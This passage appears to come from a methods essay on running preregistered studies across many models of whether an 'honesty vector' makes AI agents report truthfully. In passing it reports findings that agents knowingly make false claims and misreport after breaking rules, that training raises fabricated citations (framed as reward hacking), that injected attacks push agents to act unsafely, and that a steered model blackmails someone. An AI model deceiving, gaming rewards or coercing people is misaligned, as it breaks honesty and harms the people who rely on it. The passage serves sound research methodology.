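| 4 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 22 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Increasing the number of models from 4 to 12 cuts the error by more than 40 per cent, while quadrupling the number of reports cuts it by about 4 per cent. Even unlimited testing of 4 models would leave an error of 7.5 points, because the differences between the models would remain.

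A spread of 15 points is realistic, judging by the few studies that have applied one intervention to several models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* steered five models away from wrongly written minus signs in mathematics. Depending on the model, this flipped the sign in 3 to 39 per cent of cases on matrix determinants and in 4 to 81 per cent on integration by parts. The standard deviations across models were about 14 and 31 points, and little of that was sampling error. Random directions of the same size flipped one case in 923.

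In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) also treats the model as the unit of analysis and measures how much the required steering strength changes between chat and agent use. Real differences between models accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the estimates. Most of that variation came from one Gemma model because its steering strengths are on a far larger scale, but the differences remained clear when that model was excluded.

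Now suppose the honesty vector lowers false reports by an average of 10 points across 12 models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 0 to 20. Someone who wants to steer a thirteenth model needs the prediction interval, which also includes the spread between models:

10 ± 2.23 × √(15² + 4.6²) = 10 ± 35

The vector's effect on the next model might therefore be anywhere from a 45-point fall in false reports to a 25-point rise. If the true effects follow a bell curve with this average and spread, the vector raises false reports in about one model in four. Testing more models would narrow the range only slightly, because even if we knew the average effect exactly, the range would still run from about a 39-point fall to a 19-point rise.

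### Relatives from one family

Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so a second Llama model adds less information than a first Gemma model. The equation can account for this by splitting uᵢ into one term shared by the model family and one specific to each model. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) uses an equivalent split for trials grouped within studies.

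If the 12 models came from three families of four, and the true effects within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 4.6 to 7.0 points, about the same as with five unrelated models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which compares models' accuracy across languages, warns that treating models in the same family as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. It therefore gives each family its own baseline and its own effect of model size. Taking one model from each developer avoids most of the problem, but some correlation remains because developers train on much of the same public text.

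Averages can also hide opposite effects. When *DEPART* (2026) estimated how tokenization affects models' performance in different languages, the pooled effect was near zero because the effect was positive in some models and negative in others. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that pooling model families improves precision but averages over differences that may matter. The team should publish each model's estimate beside the average.

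*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats models as fixed rather than as a sample, which is right when the aim is to rank six named models. Babu and colleagues also hold their models fixed when computing most of their intervals, and say that the results therefore apply only to those models. Intervals computed this way don't support conclusions about language models in general. The plan here treats models as a sample, though not a truly random one, because there is no complete list of models to draw from. Its results extend to open models of similar size and training, and less securely to other models.

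### Tasks, tuning and sealed tests

A narrow set of tasks can hide a real effect or suggest a false pattern. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether a note that a claim is uncertain survives when a model compresses its memory. On ten claims, all about office work, writing the uncertainty as a labelled field instead of an aside helped by only 3.7 points in each of two Claude models, and neither result was reliable. An earlier analysis of those ten claims had also suggested that the effect depended on the model family. On 60 claims from seven settings, the gain was about 15 points in both models. Using eight kinds of agent task, with 25 test tasks of each, gives the replication some protection against these errors.

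The search for a layer and strength ends before anyone opens the test tasks, so picking the best of many settings does not inflate the result. Software can enforce this order. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that predict how fluids move, a script opened each sealed test set exactly once. It opened the later sets only if the researchers had committed the plan to their repository and had not changed it since.

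### Controls in every model

The earlier advice to test at least 19 random vectors applies to a claim about one model. For a claim about the average across models, each model can have two newly drawn random vectors and two newly built unrelated vectors, which gives 24 of each kind across the study. An arbitrary vector may well lower false reports in one model, but 24 arbitrary vectors are unlikely to lower them on average.

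Comparisons with unrelated vectors cannot establish that honesty is responsible, so the plan also includes vectors for caution and disobedience, as in the competing-target test. The team needs to test these vectors in every model, because similar total effects can have different causes and a conclusion drawn from one model may not hold for the rest. In Kwon's study, the labelled field helped by 15.8 points in one model and 15.3 in the other. But stating the uncertainty in a full sentence, one of the changes Kwon tested separately, helped by 12.5 points in the first model and 0.6 in the second.

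The positive control has to show that the tasks and the judge can register an improvement in honesty. A plain instruction to be honest may not work for this. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in a situation where honesty conflicted with confidentiality and with finishing the task. False claims came from 28 of 100 agents with an added honesty instruction and 30 of 100 without it. The instruction mainly changed their reasoning. Among the agents that made false claims, 12 of the 28 with the instruction first acknowledged that the claim was false, compared with 21 of the 30 without it. The example plan therefore keeps the honesty instruction as a baseline to beat and uses a more mechanical instruction, to quote the log, as the positive control. The team should confirm on the tuning tasks that this control works.

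### Judges and exclusions

The judge's errors matter most when they differ between conditions. In an early version of Kwon's experiment, the judge returned badly formatted answers when a memory contained two signs of uncertainty, which the scoring program counted as failures. These were the clearest successes, and more of them were miscounted in one condition than in the other. Correcting the program and repeating the experiment reduced the measured effect from 9.3 points to 4.0.

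A judge can also change during a study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge that searched the web to check whether citations existed. Its searches became less reliable during data collection, so it began to classify real works as fabricated. If a team scores all the unsteered reports before the steered ones, this kind of drift will look like an effect of steering. Scoring the reports in random order prevents this.

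Kwon also labelled 50 items by hand without knowing the condition, and agreed with the judge on 86 per cent, but the interval for the change in the effect from switching scorers ran from −15.9 to 16.0 points, as large as the effect. If the judge errs on about 10 per cent of reports, labelling 300 reports from each of two conditions would measure the difference in its error rates to within about 5 points. Two people should label the reports independently so that the study can measure how far they agree, which Kwon and Naboulsi could not do with only one annotator each.

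Exclusions can remove most of the data. Pinto dropped incoherent runs, which left only 8 of 200 pairs at one strength in one model. In the example plan, every transcript gets a scored report in every condition, and a missing or garbled report counts as neither false nor accurate.

Technical settings can exclude data without researchers noticing. In the main experiments by Babu and colleagues, one model returned no answer about 7 per cent of the time because its hidden reasoning used up the length limit. They also discovered that a general model name had silently given them an older version of a Mistral model. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template that covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on length and retries, and the rule for refusals.

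### What counts as failure

Before the study, the team should write down which results would make it give up the claim. Xu and Sun sorted their results into three categories (specific, too small to matter, and undetermined), and the team can use a similar scheme.

| Verdict | Rule for the average drop in false reports |
|---|---|
| Failed | The one-sided 95% upper limit is below 10 points |
| Supported | The 95% interval is entirely above zero, accurate reports also rise reliably, and the claim has not failed |
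| Undetermined | Any other result, or a positive control that does not work |

Researchers need to judge the label "honesty" separately from the vector's effect. If the caution vector lowers false reports as much as the honesty vector does, the honesty vector still works, but the explanation that it works by activating honesty is wrong.

With 12 models, this study would often end undecided. If the true average drop is 10 points, the study has about a 50 per cent chance of reaching "supported", before counting the requirement about accurate reports. If the vector does nothing, the study has about a 65 per cent chance of reaching "failed". With 22 unrelated models, those chances rise to about 80 and 90 per cent. There may not be 22 suitable developers of open models, in which case the team should state the lower chances in its plan rather than add related models to increase the number.

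### Plans that researchers have fixed in advance

Several recent studies of language models fixed their plans before seeing the data, and they show where such plans go wrong. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* came closest to a preregistered steering study across models. Of its 29 scored predictions, 23 held, including that Phi-4 would resist steering even though its sign decision was as easy to locate as any other model's. But the main results come from replaying a model's own solution and checking whether one sign changes. When models wrote solutions freely at high steering strengths, they often failed to produce a usable answer, so the study could not score these solutions at scale.

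*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) comes closest to the example's subject. In its preregistered tests, remedies aimed at the false report itself had little effect once an agent had broken a rule.

Many of the plans exist only in the researchers' own repositories. Babu and colleagues disclose that their five plan files have version-control timestamps but no outside registration. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) locked its plans with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits the file. It does not call this preregistration, because no public registry held the plans. Researchers can set the date on a version-control entry themselves and can keep a disappointing project private. An outside registry records the date independently and keeps a record of unfinished studies.

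Naboulsi used an outside registry, the Open Science Framework, to preregister a study of whether training encourages models to invent citations. Naboulsi first tested 12 model versions, which gave 73 per cent power for the main prediction, then added three more from the plan. Fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before the later stages of training to 56.7 per cent after them. But the main prediction, that fabrication would rise most where the temptation was greatest, failed both times. The paper reports this and lists every departure from the plan. Without the registration, it would have been easy to present the overall rise as the original hypothesis.

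A plan also has no effect if the analysis code doesn't implement it. Pinto had registered a rule that a model would enter the analysis only if steering beat random vectors, but that check never ran. Applying it afterwards removes one result. Pinto also found registered outcomes that no code in the project could have produced. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports finding no evidence that the program meant to enforce its plans had ever run. A team can catch such faults by running the full analysis on invented datasets, each designed to produce a different verdict.

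A preregistered plan can miss some choices that researchers notice only after the data arrive. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) locked its plan on 20 July 2026 but settled some details of its statistical tests five days later, when measured values were already available. It labels those choices separately so readers can give them less weight.

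Kwon preregistered a replication and specified what would count as failure. If a specified test was not significant, Kwon would label the headline claim "not shown", and if the average gain fell outside 8 to 25 points, the prediction about its size would fail. On 60 new claims, the gain was 15.6 points, almost the same as the original 15.8. This is good evidence that Kwon had not just found claims that happened to work. But the replication used only one model, and Kwon wrote both sets of claims.

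Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, kept to a rule that their data narrowly failed to meet. They wanted to know which channel delivers the attacks that make agents act unsafely. Before looking at outcomes, they required themselves to identify the agent's first exposure to an attack in at least 70 per cent of cases for each channel. They managed 69.31 per cent for one channel and declared the measurement unusable. Otherwise, they could have reported that 85 per cent of successful attacks came through responses from online services, but that figure would have reflected the benchmark's design, since 85 per cent of the classified tasks used that channel.

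*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cancelled its planned intervention because the model failed a preliminary behavioural test. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma, found the opposite of what it predicted. These outcomes suggest that the plans limited what the researchers could report.

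None of these studies uses an externally registered plan to test whether a virtue vector changes behaviour across a broad sample of models, and no such study appears to have been published.

### Review before the results

*Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) explains that a journal or conference that approves a registered report's protocol commits to publishing the results whatever they show, provided the researchers follow the protocol. Preregistration alone does not oblige anyone to publish a failure. The large priming replications were registered reports.

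Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. Reviewers for a NeurIPS 2020 workshop and its successor assessed experimental protocols before results existed. Vaccaro now asks conferences to consider dedicated tracks for preregistered studies.

In *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, Massacci (2026) proposes that software engineering conferences review a study's proposal and method one year, then let anyone carry out the plan and submit a short report the following year. This would suit steering research well, because several teams could run one approved plan on different open models, and a team with no stake in the steering vector would have a reason to test it.

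### The objection that plans slow research

Exploration matters in a young field, and a detailed plan takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists recommended preregistration overall but said it could cause stress and lengthen projects. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who argue that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it.

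Vaccaro argues that the low cost of running experiments on language models makes preregistered plans more necessary. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether the models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The results ranged from the opposite of anchoring to effects stronger than usually found in people. A researcher could have picked three of the tested models and reported a consistent human-like bias.

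The objection is right that early work, such as the first hundred attempts to find an honesty vector, doesn't need to be preregistered. Most of the studies discussed so far are best read as exploratory in this sense. A team needs a plan once it wants to claim that a vector works in general. Before then, it only has to label its results as exploratory and count what it tried. The confirmatory study can also contain branches, as long as the plan specifies them. For example, the team could plan to include the next largest size from each developer if fewer than 12 models pass the screening.

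A more serious problem is that researchers may already know the result when they register. Anyone with an open model can run the entire experiment before registering it, whereas a psychologist cannot test people who have not yet been recruited. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, which makes deception riskier but still depends on their honesty. A stronger safeguard is to test on something that does not exist at registration. Outsiders could write the test tasks after the plan is public, or researchers could commit to testing the next model each developer releases, though this second option means waiting.

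### Closed models

Steering requires access to a model's activations. People who use a closed model through its public interface see only text, so they cannot repeat some of the most widely discussed experiments, such as Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "desperate" vector.

Outside researchers and a developer could run a joint study. The researchers would register the plan and withhold the test tasks until the developer had built the vector and published a hash of the file. The developer would then run the tasks and return every output under coded labels for the researchers to judge. The agreement should give the researchers the right to publish whatever the result. The researchers would still have to trust that the developer had added the right vector, unless a third party with access to the weights, such as a government institute, checked this.

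The alternative is to test the same claim on open models and state what that leaves out. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's emotion research on a Gemma model. It examined how the 171 emotion vectors relate to one another and defined steering experiments with them, but did not run those experiments. So it can support the claim that other models represent emotions in a similar way, but not the claim that desperation makes a model blackmail someone.

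Even a complete set of steering tests on open models would provide little evidence about a particular closed model. The wide prediction interval in the example is already calculated on the assumption that the next model resembles the others. A closed model may be much larger and trained differently, so the real uncertainty is greater. Failure in the open models would count against the general claim that honesty vectors make agents report truthfully, but a developer's claim about its own model would remain untested until someone with access ran the experiment.
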